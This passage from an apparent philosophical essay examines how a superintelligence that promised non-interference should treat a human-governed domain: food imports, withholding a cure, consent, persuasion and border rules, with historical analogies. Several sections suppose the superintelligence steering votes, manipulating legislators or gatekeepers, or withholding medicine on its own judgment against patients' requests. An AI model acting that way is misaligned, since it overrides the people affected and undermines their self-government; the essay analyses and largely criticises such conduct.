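Regular gifts of food may create the most dependence, although they look the kindest, because free food would close farms faster than cheap food. The published instructions create the least dependence, but they could still discourage the domain's own plant breeders, and they would protect the domain less if the crop needed a fertilizer that only the superintelligence could make.

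If the domain wants to buy food anyway, it could ask for terms that keep refusal possible:

- **Reserves:** With two years' food in store, it could import everything and still have time to reopen its farms.
- **Retained skills:** Some farms would stay open and train new farmers, even at a loss.
- **Several suppliers:** No single seller would provide most of the food. This is hard to arrange when the superintelligence runs everything across the border, and buying from copies of it would not help.
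- **Notice before withdrawal:** The superintelligence would keep selling at the usual price for a fixed period after announcing that it would stop.

These terms can partly replace one another. The domain is safe if

notice period + (months of food in store ÷ share of food imported) ≥ months needed to reopen the farms

With all its food imported and six months' supply in store, the domain would need 18 months' notice, since 18 + 6/1 = 24.

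The economist Kierzkowski thinks complete independence in strategic goods would be costly, unwise and almost impossible, and recommends that countries aim to depend on each other instead. The human-governed domain probably can't make the dependence mutual, because it has little that a superintelligence needs. It would have to rely more on its own precautions, since a notice period is only another promise by the superintelligence.

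Keeping a tenth of the farms open would use 3,000 workers, about a tenth of the labor that imports could save. If those farmers could train enough others to cut the rebuilding time to one year, the domain would need less than six months' notice.

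## Is withholding cures and knowledge itself interference?

If a superintelligence never trades with a human-governed domain, nobody there comes to depend on it, but nobody gets its cures either. If it has a cure for a disease that kills 2,000 people there every year, withholding it for twenty years would mean 40,000 deaths. The patients' families may well feel that the superintelligence has done something to them. Whether they are right depends partly on how it withholds the cure.

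### Four ways to withhold a cure

| Conduct | Example | Act or omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Not offering | The superintelligence has the cure, and nobody asks about it | Omission |
| Refusing | A hospital asks for the cure, and the superintelligence says no | Omission, although saying no is an act |
| Hiding | A doctor asks whether a cure exists, and the superintelligence says it knows of none | Act |
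| Blocking | A woman across the border sets out with medicine for her brother, and the superintelligence stops her | Act |

Pettit's definition of interference sorts these cases fairly well. Blocking removes an option the brother would otherwise have had, and the lie misrepresents the doctor's options. Not offering the cure does neither, because the patients never had it. A plain refusal also leaves their options unchanged.

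Blocking a cure can look like refusing to provide one, because the superintelligence runs everything on its side, presumably including the pharmacies. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) offers a way to distinguish the two. In one of its examples, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison, then returns a year later and removes the seal. The worker kills the people who drink the water, even though he had protected them, because his help was already complete. Medicine in the sister's bag is also complete help, and it doesn't belong to the superintelligence. Taking it from her is therefore an act, unlike declining to make it.

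### The case that omissions cannot interfere

Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may drive past one person who also needs rescuing, but he may not drive over someone lying in the road. On this view, a promise of non-interference is a promise not to do certain things, so the superintelligence can keep it by doing nothing.

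Dalrymple's verdict that withholding a cure breaches no boundary supports the same conclusion. The worry that curing cancer might itself breach a boundary drawn around the body is a good objection to releasing a cure into the water supply, but a poor one to offering a pill, which a patient can choose to take.

But the superintelligence may contribute to deaths just by being there. Suppose the domain's own researchers would have found a cure in fifteen years, but closed their laboratory because they assumed the superintelligence already had one. The deaths after year fifteen are then partly an effect of its presence. A lifeguard who refuses to swim is in a similar position if the other strong swimmers went home when they saw him. The superintelligence could avoid this by announcing early, and truthfully, that it will never share a cure.

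### The duty to rescue

Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you should wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer thought distance made no difference, and concluded that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief than they do.

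The usual objection to Singer's principle is that it is too demanding, because there is always another child to help and a person who kept giving would soon have little left. This hardly applies to a superintelligence that could make 2,000 doses with almost no sacrifice. The main difficulty is Singer's condition that helping must not sacrifice anything of comparable importance, because sharing the cure might reduce the domain's independence. Few people would think that avoiding a small loss of independence matters as much as saving 2,000 lives a year, but some would say that preserving self-government itself does.

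James Rachels went further in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The example is less persuasive than it looks because both men want the boy dead for money, and that motive may be so bad that it hides any other difference. A superintelligence that lets patients die to keep its word has a different motive, so its case is not much like Jones's.

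Singer and Rachels give strong reasons to think that withholding the cure can be very wrong, but they don't show that it is interference. Jones didn't interfere with his cousin, but that doesn't excuse him. The families' complaint is better described as one about a failure to rescue, which a promise to stay out was never meant to excuse.

The promise is an especially weak excuse for refusing a request, because the person you made a promise to can release you from it. If the woman who inherited her mother's house asks her brother what he thinks, he can answer without breaking his promise to stay out of her decision. The hospital may not have the authority to release the superintelligence on the domain's behalf, but if the people who do have it ask, the superintelligence needs another reason to refuse. It might argue that the domain will be stronger for finding its own cure, but it would then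 be deciding for the patients that this benefit justifies their deaths.

### The right to share in science

Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 made this a treaty obligation for the states that join it. Human rights lawyers usually divide such obligations into duties to respect a right by not obstructing it, to protect it from others, and to fulfill it by providing something. Only a breach of the duty to respect looks much like interference.

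During the AIDS epidemic, drug companies sued South Africa's government in 1998 over a law that would have made cheaper medicines available. They dropped the case in 2001 after a public outcry. Not giving their pills away would only have been a failure to help, but the companies went to court to block people from buying cheaper copies. They could argue that nobody would pay for research without patents. A superintelligence couldn't make that argument, since it presumably wouldn't need the income.

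The right mainly binds states in how they treat people under their authority, so the patients could more easily invoke it against their own parliament than against the superintelligence. If parliament banned the medicine to keep the domain independent, it would have to justify the ban to the patients.

### Isolated peoples and the risk of contact

The closest human parallel is the treatment of Indigenous peoples who live without regular contact with the outside world. Their neighbors have vaccines and antibiotics that could save lives but mostly do not offer them.

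The main reason is that contact has killed so many people. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil in Facing the Covid-19*, the Nambikwara lost 90 percent of their population in the eight years to 1956. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* explains that Brazil sent out contact missions for decades, and that the deaths led its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, to change its policy. Since 1987, Funai has studied uncontacted peoples from a distance, worked to protect their land, and let them decide whether to make contact.

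In the *Science* editorial *Protecting isolated tribes*, the anthropologists Walker and Hill (2015) called on governments to replace this policy with controlled contact. They argued that isolation would not last, because loggers, miners and drug smugglers were already entering the forest, and that a planned meeting would be safer than an accidental one. They wanted doctors and cultural translators to stay for at least a year, according to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*. Hill added that people who come out of isolation often say they had stayed away because they feared enslavement or death. If so, they were not refusing medicine when they refused contact. But Hill heard this from people who had already made contact, and those still in the forest may have other reasons.

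Much of the evidence comes from *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015), which collects records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median epidemic, 32 people died out of 180. Death rates fell over time, from about 24 percent a year for a contact in 1963 to a predicted 10 percent for one in 2015. In a group of 180, that would still mean about 18 deaths in a year. The epidemics recorded since 2000 each killed under 5 percent, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis outbreaks of a kind that rarely kills.

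In Hill's experience, constant medical care and extra food could bring deaths close to zero. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Ache people in Paraguay in 1978, one died. In another Ache group of 35, which a missionary family has looked after since 1979, nobody died from contact. These are small, selected cases. The same paper reports that missionaries looked after the Yora in Peru for up to six months and then went on leave, and that dozens of people died within a few weeks of the care stopping.

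Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, replied that contact by outsiders is always fatal and that the choice must belong to the people themselves. "Always" seems too strong, given the group of 35, but the point about choice doesn't depend on the death rate. Eighteen experts signed a letter from Funai rejecting the proposal. They warned that "there is never absolute control in contact situations" (quoted in Stabroek News, *Brazilian government rejects calls for forced contact with isolated Amazonian tribes*, 2016), and expected contact to lead to the loss of land and autonomy as well as lives.

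Later evidence gives the no-contact policy some support. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) used satellite images to follow the largest known isolated group, 500 to 1,000 people in the Brazilian state of Acre. The area the group clears for villages and gardens has grown by about 17 percent a year since 2015. Some of that may come from better tools, but the group is probably growing too. Smaller groups remain in serious danger. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* had earlier suggested basing each group's policy on whether it was growing, which seems more sensible than one rule for all.

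The strongest argument for leaving isolated peoples alone is that contact can infect them with diseases such as measles. A superintelligence could presumably deliver a cure without spreading disease, so that argument would not justify withholding one. It would have to appeal to autonomy instead, and that argument is much weaker when people know about the medicine and are asking for it.

### No contact without abandonment

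The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since considered what a state owes to people it must not contact, in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024), a ruling made public in March 2025. The Tagaeri and Taromenane live by hunting, fishing and gathering in an oil-rich part of the Amazon. Ecuador banned oil drilling and logging in part of their territory in 1999 but did not mark the boundaries until 2007, and illegal loggers kept coming in. In March 2013, members of a neighboring people killed between 30 and 50 people from the two groups in revenge for an earlier attack.

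The Court treated the decision to stay isolated as an exercise of self-determination, so it judged a government's conduct by whether officials took the precautions needed to avoid contact and kept other people out. The UN guidelines it relied on call for measures to stop outsiders from affecting isolated people even by accident, though governments may monitor them from a distance.

Yet the Court also held that respecting isolation "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate", as translated in Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025). Ecuador still had to protect their lives, health and food. It was responsible for the deaths in 2013, although no official took part, because it knew an attack was coming and failed to prevent it. The state therefore violated the population's rights by failing to act, while it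 also had a duty not to contact them.

Ecuador can meet many of these duties without going near isolated people. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights suggested protecting their health with a sanitary cordon, which means controlling disease in surrounding settlements. It also accepted exceptions to the ban on entering their land, if the law states them clearly in advance and they are meant to protect the people or deal with an exceptional emergency. Any such step must be proportionate to its effect on their way of life.

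A superintelligence could similarly promise to keep infections on its own side from reaching the domain, and say in advance which emergencies would lead it to offer help. But a cordon would not help the 2,000 patients if their disease starts inside the domain, and a disease that kills the same number every year may not count as an emergency. The parallel is also imperfect because Ecuador has legal duties to everyone in its territory, while the superintelligence does not govern the domain.

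The Court favors keeping away when the risks are uncertain. Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025) explains that the state must act to prevent serious or irreversible harm even without scientific certainty, and here the harm is contact itself. One judge objected that this could lead to bans on activity wherever isolated people might later turn up. But for the patients, the irreversible harm is death, so caution alone doesn't determine whether the superintelligence should stay silent.

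Two young sisters survived the 2013 attack, and the attackers took them away. The Court found that the girls could not safely return to isolation, so Ecuador had to look after them. When one of them later had a baby, health workers took a blood sample without her consent. The Court found that this violated her rights, even though the state was obliged to provide her with care.

### People as wildlife

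The Daoist superintelligence in *Humble Superintelligence* regards people as a nature lover regards wild animals, so it would probably let the patients die. Its attitude has some appeal, because such an AI would never decide it knew better than people how they should live.

A follow-up comment on the essay, apparently by Harris, went further than his earlier worry about invisible management. It argued that seeing people as wildlife would give a superintelligence "essentially unlimited license to experiment or 'manage' us". A park ranger who loves wolves may leave an injured one to die, but he may also put radio collars on others or shoot some of the pack to protect the deer, and the wolves have no say in any of it. The comment's alternative is a superintelligence that belongs to a society with people and so has to treat them as ends in themselves.

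This objection seems right about refusing a cure. The ranger can't ask the wolf whether it wants treatment, but the hospital has told the superintelligence what it wants. If the superintelligence refuses because it finds a human life with disease more natural, it is putting its own idea of human life ahead of the wishes of the people living it. The objection is weaker when nobody has asked for a cure, since the superintelligence might be waiting to be invited out of courtesy.

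### What comes with a cure

A superintelligence that wanted to help could still worry that a cure would bring other effects with it. How much else it brings depends partly on the disease. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, as the World Health Organization declared in 1980, and a cure like that leaves no lasting dependence because people no longer need routine vaccination against the disease. But people with type 1 diabetes need insulin for life. If the superintelligence supplied a drug like insulin and then stopped, the patients would be in much the same position as the Yora when the missionaries left.

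Publishing the recipe would let people in the domain make the drug themselves, but it would also teach them methods that may have other uses. If the treatment used an engineered virus to carry a gene into patients' cells, the same methods might help someone build a virus that spreads disease. Finished doses would reveal less, although chemists could learn something by analyzing them. The superintelligence might therefore have a good reason to supply the drug without publishing the recipe, but the domain would then depend on it for supplies.

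Even gifts given without any conversation affect the people who receive them. Villagers near the isolated group in Acre leave machetes and axes for the group. These gifts are useful, but they are also an attempt to influence the group, because the villagers hope they will discourage raids. Walker and colleagues point out that steel tools may explain part of the growth in the group's gardens.

A cure would also change who votes. Over ten years it would save 20,000 people, of whom 12,000 would vote if their turnout matched the rest of the domain's. That is the margin by which self-government would win the referendum with 51 percent. If all 12,000 voted against self-government out of gratitude, the result would be a tie. That is very unlikely, but withholding the cure isn't neutral either, because those 12,000 people would be dead and unable to vote.

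The superintelligence therefore can't avoid influencing the domain, whether it shares the cure or not. It can avoid steering if it decides without considering the vote. For instance, it could announce that it will give a treatment for any fatal disease to any hospital that asks, on the same terms each time. Schwitzgebel recommends that a cautious AI take a small step, then wait to see how people react. The superintelligence could begin with one hospital, but if it waited a year before supplying the others, most of that year's 2,000 patients would die.

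## Who can consent to contact, each person or the whole society?

Under consent-gated contact, the superintelligence may deal with the people of the domain only when they ask or agree. That could require consent from each person separately or from all of them together. For example, a hospital might ask the superintelligence for a treatment on behalf of patients who want one, while their neighbors want nothing from across the border to come in.

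### One person's contact and everyone's surroundings

Suppose parliament bans all contact and 51 percent of voters support the ban. The other 294,000 voters can't even send the superintelligence a letter. The 2,000 people who die of the curable disease each year are a fifth of one percent of the population, too few to win a vote by themselves. If individual consent were enough, each patient could decide whether to take the medicine, as patients do with any other.

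Contact often affects more people than the one who chose it. A farmer who asks the superintelligence when to plant may harvest twice as much as his neighbors, who must then ask it too or risk going out of business. A candidate for parliament who takes its advice may beat every candidate who doesn't. The neighbors and the losing candidates did not agree to this contact, yet the superintelligence now helps shape their society.

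Individual consent also makes it almost impossible for a society to stay isolated. Suppose each of the million residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening a channel to the superintelligence in a given year, and they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

| Each resident's chance of opening a channel in a year | Average number of openings | Chance that somebody opens one |
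|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

For a society of a million people to have a 90 percent chance of ten years without contact, each resident's yearly chance of making contact would have to be about 1 in 95 million, if residents acted independently. But people copy one another, so contacts would cluster, and years without contact would be more common than under independence. Even so, a society of that size could hardly count on nobody being curious, desperate or ill.

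Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite fault. If each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, somebody will refuse 99.995 percent of the time, and the patients will almost never get their medicine. To have a real choice, the domain needs some institution that can decide for everyone when residents disagree.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Much of the law on collective consent concerns Indigenous peoples. The *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention* (1989), a treaty from the UN's labor agency, the ILO, requires governments to consult these peoples, through their representative institutions, about measures that may affect them directly. Consultation must aim at agreement or consent, but a government that consults properly and fails to get consent has not broken this rule. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) is not a treaty, but it goes further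 and calls for free, prior and informed consent.

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Human Rights Council's expert body on Indigenous rights, explains the three conditions. Consent is free if nobody used coercion, intimidation or manipulation to get it. It is prior if people have time to think and join the discussion while the plan can still change. It is informed if they receive accurate information about matters such as the project's size, pace and reversibility, in a form they understand.

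Under the study's reading, individuals can't exercise this right, because it is meant to protect the group. Each people decides which of its own institutions speak for it. That choice can be difficult where colonial rule has weakened those institutions or an organization claims a mandate it doesn't have. The domain's elected parliament avoids some of these problems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that leaders speaking to outsiders may exaggerate their group's unity.

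Lawyers disagree about whether the right is a veto. According to the Human Rights Council study, arguing about the word mostly distracts from the right itself, and a government that proceeds after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and must justify itself. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court held that once the law recognizes a people's right to control land, others generally need their consent to use it. The government can proceed without consent only if it has consulted them, has a compelling objective, acts proportionately and does not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. That is close to a veto, though a court can override a refusal.

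A case from Norway shows how consultation can count against the people it was meant to protect. Jovsset Ánte Sara, a Sami reindeer herder, challenged an order to reduce his herd. Norway's Supreme Court ruled against him and cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support its decision, although the consultation had not led to consent. The Human Rights Council study raises the concern that such rulings will discourage people from taking part. The domain's parliament might likewise refuse to discuss terms with the superintelligence if joining the talks could later be treated as agreement.

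Colombia held about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed 30 percent of the projects, yet 95 percent reached what the study calls favorable outcomes. If both figures cover the same cases, about 47 projects met opposition and at least 39 of those still ended favorably. The figures don't distinguish opponents who changed their minds from those whose opposition failed.

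In Canada, First Nations signed benefit agreements for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, sometimes because they believed they couldn't stop an unwanted mine. The people of the domain might likewise agree to contact now, in the hope of better terms, if they expect the superintelligence to get in eventually. Their consent therefore means more if they believe the promise of non-interference, because otherwise refusing wouldn't seem like a real option.

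### The right to leave

A ban on contact is easier to defend if anyone who dislikes it can leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies almost entirely on this freedom to leave, which he regards as the individual's only fundamental right. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) describes his idea of a free society as an archipelago of communities in "a sea of mutual toleration". In such a society, a community need not value personal freedom, but it may not stop its members from leaving.

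By this standard, parliament could ban contact as long as people could emigrate, but the superintelligence would not have to help enforce the ban. Okin reports in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that Kukathas thinks an immigrant community that practices coerced marriage can't expect the wider society to enforce such a marriage against a daughter who appeals for help. Similarly, if Ruth the nurse crossed the border on her own, declining to send her back would not be interference by the superintelligence.

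Leaving the domain would be drastic, however, because the superintelligence runs the only other place to live. Returning would also be a problem, because Ruth would bring back what she had learned, and that would be a form of contact for everyone else. Parliament could protect those who stayed by barring people from returning, but a patient who left for treatment might then never see her family again. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with an 1899 letter from Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese woman who thought she could break with tradition but felt bound by love for her parents.

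The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin had a deeper objection to Kukathas, who judges a way of life by whether its members acquiesce in it. They may acquiesce because they have no power, or because they have learned from birth to think themselves inferior. Okin's examples include Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel that taught boys almost no secular subjects. A boy with a gift for music may be free to leave, but his education has prepared him for little except religious study. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin argues that women in many cultures are much less able than men to choose a life outside their community.

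Kukathas doubts that people anywhere choose their lives very carefully, and in a passage that Fagan quotes, he attributes much of what we do to "caprice rather than deliberation". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a life is yours only if you have reflected on it, but it is weak against Okin, because people who have never imagined living anywhere else can't leave even on a whim.

Another approach is to limit what the group may do to its own members. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends "external protections", which shield a minority from outsiders, but rejects "internal restrictions", which a minority imposes on its members. A rule against the superintelligence advertising in the domain would be an external protection, while punishing a resident for asking it a question would be an internal restriction. The two can be hard to separate, because a ban on advertisements would achieve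 little unless residents were also barred from requesting them and passing them on.

Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that this debate offers women too few options, leaving or state intervention, because scholars have overlooked the state's role in making women vulnerable within their groups. The superintelligence could likewise make people vulnerable within their society. If parliament punishes letter writers because it fears the superintelligence, the superintelligence might help them more by becoming less frightening than by offering to rescue them.

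### Children and later generations

A right to leave does little for young children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered the case of two Old Order Amish fathers and one conservative Amish Mennonite father who were fined $5 each for refusing to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade. The opinions, published by Teaching American History, show that the Court accepted that high school could endanger the Amish way of life and thought another year or two of it would do little for the children. Wisconsin argued that those who later left the Amish would be unprepared. The Court called this speculative because the state had no specific evidence that people were leaving or that those who did would become a burden.

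Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the case concerned the children's future and that a court should ask those who were mature enough what they wanted. Justice Byron White pointed out that many Amish children left the community as adults, according to Morgan's encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1986). Justice Potter Stewart replied to Douglas that nothing in the record suggested these children disagreed with their parents about religion. But agreement at 14 is weak evidence if Okin is right about how upbringing shapes what people accept.

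The ruling gives only limited support to a parliament that wants to keep children from all contact. The Amish children had completed eight grades of school, and the Amish delay baptism, which carries heavy obligations, until late adolescence. Under an information blackout, children might know only what their teachers told them about the other side, and by 18 they could find the idea of contact absurd.

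An open border would also affect children. A girl who has asked the superintelligence for help with her homework since she was six may be unable, at 18, to imagine making a decision without it. Any upbringing would shape her preferences, but some would leave her more able to choose either life. Human teachers could tell her honestly about life across the border and make sure she can manage without the superintelligence. As an adult, she could then decide for herself whether to have contact, as young Amish people decide whether to be baptized.

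A referendum also binds people who were too young to vote in it. Suppose the domain's 600,000 voters are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80. About 9,700 people then join the electorate each year and as many leave it, so after 31 years half the voters have never had a say about the border. They need a chance to vote on it and a parliament that can still act on the result. The Canadian court's condition about future generations suggests a sensible limit. One generation could accept medicines from the superintelligence, but it should not give away the power to refuse them later.

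### Consent to a superior persuader

Free, prior and informed consent excludes manipulation but allows honest persuasion. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even trying to persuade people about politics with reasons tends to be disrespectful. People often keep their political beliefs partly because those beliefs connect them to friends or support their self-image. A persuader can ignore this, which is insensitive, point it out, which is insulting, or quietly work around it, which is manipulative.

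Marshall thinks fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect. If you understand what might happen and still invite someone to change your mind by any means, even underhanded tricks may be permissible. On this view, if a member of parliament invited the superintelligence to argue her out of supporting self-government, it might not wrong her by trying.

Informed consent to persuasion is hard to get. Marshall imagines a man at a public booth who claims the moon landing was a hoax and invites people to change his mind. A skilled persuader dismantles his whole view of the world and ignores the signs that this is devastating him. The man agreed to an argument without realizing how much he could lose. Marshall also discusses canvassers who swap personal stories with voters and avoid judging them. A ten-minute conversation of this kind can shift opinion by several points for months.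 The method depends on voters not feeling manipulated, so it probably wouldn't work as well if the canvassers fully explained it first.

Marshall suggests that two people with similar training could perhaps agree to use every trick on each other. No training would make a human the equal of a superintelligence, so the member of parliament doesn't have that option.

Inequality between the parties can't be enough to make consent invalid, since a patient can consent to surgery even though she knows far less than her surgeon. But she can ask another surgeon, and a court can punish her surgeon for misleading her. The people of the domain have neither protection against the superintelligence, so their consent is more doubtful the more it depends on what the superintelligence told them. One test is whether they would still agree if a human clerk read them the same proposal in plain, fixed wording.

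Even valid consent from the member of parliament covers only her. If the superintelligence changes her mind and she then casts the deciding vote, it has changed the law for a million people who took no part in the conversation.

People may also need contact before they can give informed consent to it. The superintelligence knows best what it would offer, and some of what matters can only be learned by living it, as in Paul's vampire example. Some first steps can still be legitimate. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug don't know what it will do to them, but they know the dose, how long the trial lasts and that they can stop. The domain could similarly choose a hundred willing residents by lot to spend a month across the border and report back. Since the visit might change what they want, they could give evidence without voting on what to do next.

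### Making consent more reliable

If only humans may start contact, the superintelligence can't choose whom to approach or when. The 1982 principles on satellite television had a similar aim when they called for agreement before broadcasts began. But the rule controls only the first question in a conversation. The superintelligence could write each answer to prompt the next question, and after enough questions it may be choosing the subject.

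A waiting period would reduce the effect of a persuasive conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on opinion had faded within ten months. If persuasion by a superintelligence faded as quickly, a vote after ten months without contact would mostly reflect what people would have thought if it had never spoken to them. But about 1,700 patients would die during those ten months, so long waits suit decisions about self-government much better than decisions about medicine.

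Repeated votes can protect people or wear them down. Indigenous peoples already complain of "consultation fatigue". Suppose a yes vote opens the border for good, a no vote only postpones the question, and each vote has a 10 percent chance of a yes. After 20 votes, the chance that the border has opened is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Requiring two yes votes in a row would cut this to about 16 percent. Real votes aren't independent, because most people don't change their minds at random, but whoever can keep asking still has an advantage. A better rule would make consent expire. The UN Human Rights Council study recommends something similar, with agreed times to review and renew consent, and separate consent for each part of a project.

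Trial periods should also end on a fixed date unless people vote to continue. Otherwise, those who have come to depend on contact can keep it by doing nothing. Even a renewal vote may favor contact, because the trial has changed the voters. Parliament could keep some districts out of the trial and require a majority there as well, since residents of those districts could see how their neighbors fared without having taken the superintelligence's advice for a year themselves.

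These precautions can all fail, so it matters whether the domain can reverse the effects of mistaken consent. Parliament can close a service that answers questions, as long as people still know how to manage without it, but it can't make engineers forget a battery design. One reasonable division would let individuals consent to contact that mainly affects them and is easy to stop, such as taking a course of medicine, and require renewed collective consent for contact that spreads or lasts. Parliament would still have to review the division regularly, because a service that starts with a few farmers could soon determine whether farmers who never use it can make a living.

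## How do information blackout, consent-gated contact and open exchange compare?

Parliament can regulate contact only if it can detect and stop that contact, and whether it can depends on the border rule. The three candidate rules need more detail before anyone could implement them.

| | Information blackout | Consent-gated contact | Open exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may cross | Nothing from the superintelligence | Whatever parliament has asked for, or a resident has asked for within parliament's rules | Anything except force and fraud |
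| Who controls the border | The superintelligence on its side, guards on the other | Gatekeepers who answer to parliament | Nobody, though courts hear complaints |
| How people notice a breach | Something arrives that no human in the domain made | Something arrives that matches no recorded request | Someone shows that they were a victim of lies or force |
| What happens next | Guards seize it, and the superintelligence closes the channel | Gatekeepers return it, and parliament may suspend that kind of contact | The superintelligence corrects the lie and pays for the damage |

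As with a treaty, the remedies depend heavily on the superintelligence's cooperation.

### The six situations under each rule

| Situation | Information blackout | Consent-gated contact | Open exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know that the superintelligence exists | Allowed only if the rule makes an exception for this fact, since otherwise someone must hide it | Allowed, because people can't ask for contact with something they have never heard of | Allowed |
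| The film is visible from inside the domain | Forbidden | Forbidden on an open screen, because one person's request would expose the neighbors too | Allowed, since choosing among true scenes is probably not fraud |
| It answers questions | Forbidden | Allowed, but the request covers the subject and not the effect of the answer | Allowed if the answers are honest |
| It trades machine parts for grain | Forbidden, partly because engineers can learn from the parts | Allowed on terms that parliament has approved | Allowed, and either side may stop at any time |
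| A traveler brings home a battery design | A breach, although nobody intended it | A breach, but parliament may decide to keep the design | Allowed |
| It withholds the cure | Required | Required until someone asks, and allowed after that | Allowed, though it may also give the cure away |

None of the three rules requires the superintelligence to share the cure, because they only limit what may cross the border. A duty to rescue would need a separate promise.

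Under a blackout, it doesn't matter how persuasive the superintelligence is, because nobody hears it. Nobody has to judge its motives either, since the rule bans weather forecasts as well as lies. But the blackout has to be enforced. If people don't know that the superintelligence exists, officials must deceive every new generation. If they do know, parliament must stop them from asking about it and from passing on what they learn. Suppose the traveler describes the battery to ten people, and each of them tells ten others the next day. At that rate, a million people could hear about it within six days. Parliament would then have to give up the blackout or treat citizens as criminals for sharing what they heard.

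Consent-gated contact lets the hospital get its medicine and keeps the film off the screen, which is probably close to what most residents want. Its weakness is that a few gatekeepers control which choices are offered and how they are described. Suppose the superintelligence could supply 200 kinds of goods and advice, and a committee of five has time to put ten of them before parliament each year. The committee then settles most questions by leaving them off the list. It also chooses the wording, and "Shall we import cheaper food?" and "Shall we close a tenth of our farms every year?" could describe the same proposal. A superintelligence that wanted to steer the domain might need to win over only three of the committee's five members.

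Under open exchange, nobody decides what residents may know. Patients can get a cure without waiting for a vote, and a bad government can't keep people ignorant. But the domain could disappear without anyone choosing it. If 3 percent of residents left every year, and births matched deaths among the rest, half the population would be gone in 23 years. Many of those who left might have wanted the domain to survive. The people who stayed could also keep their parliament but vote for whatever the superintelligence advised. Neither outcome involves force or fraud, so the superintelligence could have kept its promise throughout.

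### Dutch news in Nagasaki

Japan ran something like consent-gated contact for more than two centuries. By 1641 its military government, the shogunate, had expelled the Portuguese and Spanish and limited European trade to the Dutch at the port of Nagasaki. Chinese merchants traded there too, so the country was never completely closed.

In 1630 the shogunate also banned 32 works by the Jesuit Matteo Ricci and other Europeans, along with any book meant to spread Christianity (Sakanishi, 2018). Books that only described the customs of Christian countries remained legal, so someone had to decide whether an author was describing the religion or promoting it.

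The Dutch had to report foreign news as a condition of trade with Japan. Matsukata's *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* shows how both the Dutch and Japanese officials shaped those reports. In 1689 the Dutch governor-general in Asia told his chief in Nagasaki to describe the brutality of two Catholic kings, hoping to turn Japanese policy in favor of the Dutch. In 1758 a later chief blamed a shortage of silk on a war in Bengal, though his company no longer wanted to ship silk because it lost money. He wrote that the Japanese "would believe almost everything". They concluded that Bengal was suffering because it had let in several European nations instead of only the Dutch, and the Dutch did not contradict them. Officials in Nagasaki then left the war out of that year's report to the government in Edo, now Tokyo.

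Rival sources of news made it harder for the Dutch to deceive the Japanese. In 1683 Nagasaki's magistrate learned from ships from Siam, now Thailand, that Chinese troops had taken control of Cambodia. He sent interpreters to check this with the Dutch and was upset that they had not reported it. The Dutch were more diligent about news from Siam from the next year. By the middle of the eighteenth century few ships came from Southeast Asia, and the Dutch found the Japanese easy to deceive. In 1809 they reported that the Dutch royal family had adopted a brother of the French ruler, when Napoleon had actually put his brother on the Dutch throne. But Russian and British ships had begun to appear and Japanese officials were asking harder questions, and the Dutch chief decided to admit that the Prince of Orange was living in exile in England.

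Japan's policy of controlled contact ended because a stronger power demanded entry. According to the National Diet Library's *Opening of Japan and Japan-Netherlands Relations*, the Dutch warned in 1852 that an American fleet was coming, but the shogunate made no special preparations. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853, returned the next year and obtained a treaty that opened two ports. Controlled contact had still been useful, because Japanese scholars who had learned science and medicine from Dutch books helped the country modernize quickly.

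A superintelligence that keeps its promise will not send a fleet, but its news reports would be a worse problem than the Dutch ones were. The Dutch were no cleverer than the Japanese, and could mislead them simply by being their main source of news about places they could not visit.

### Television in Bhutan

Bhutan banned television until June 1999. Its ban on satellite dishes was "more flouted than followed", according to the magazine Himal Southasian, and dishes were visible across the skyline of the capital, Thimphu.

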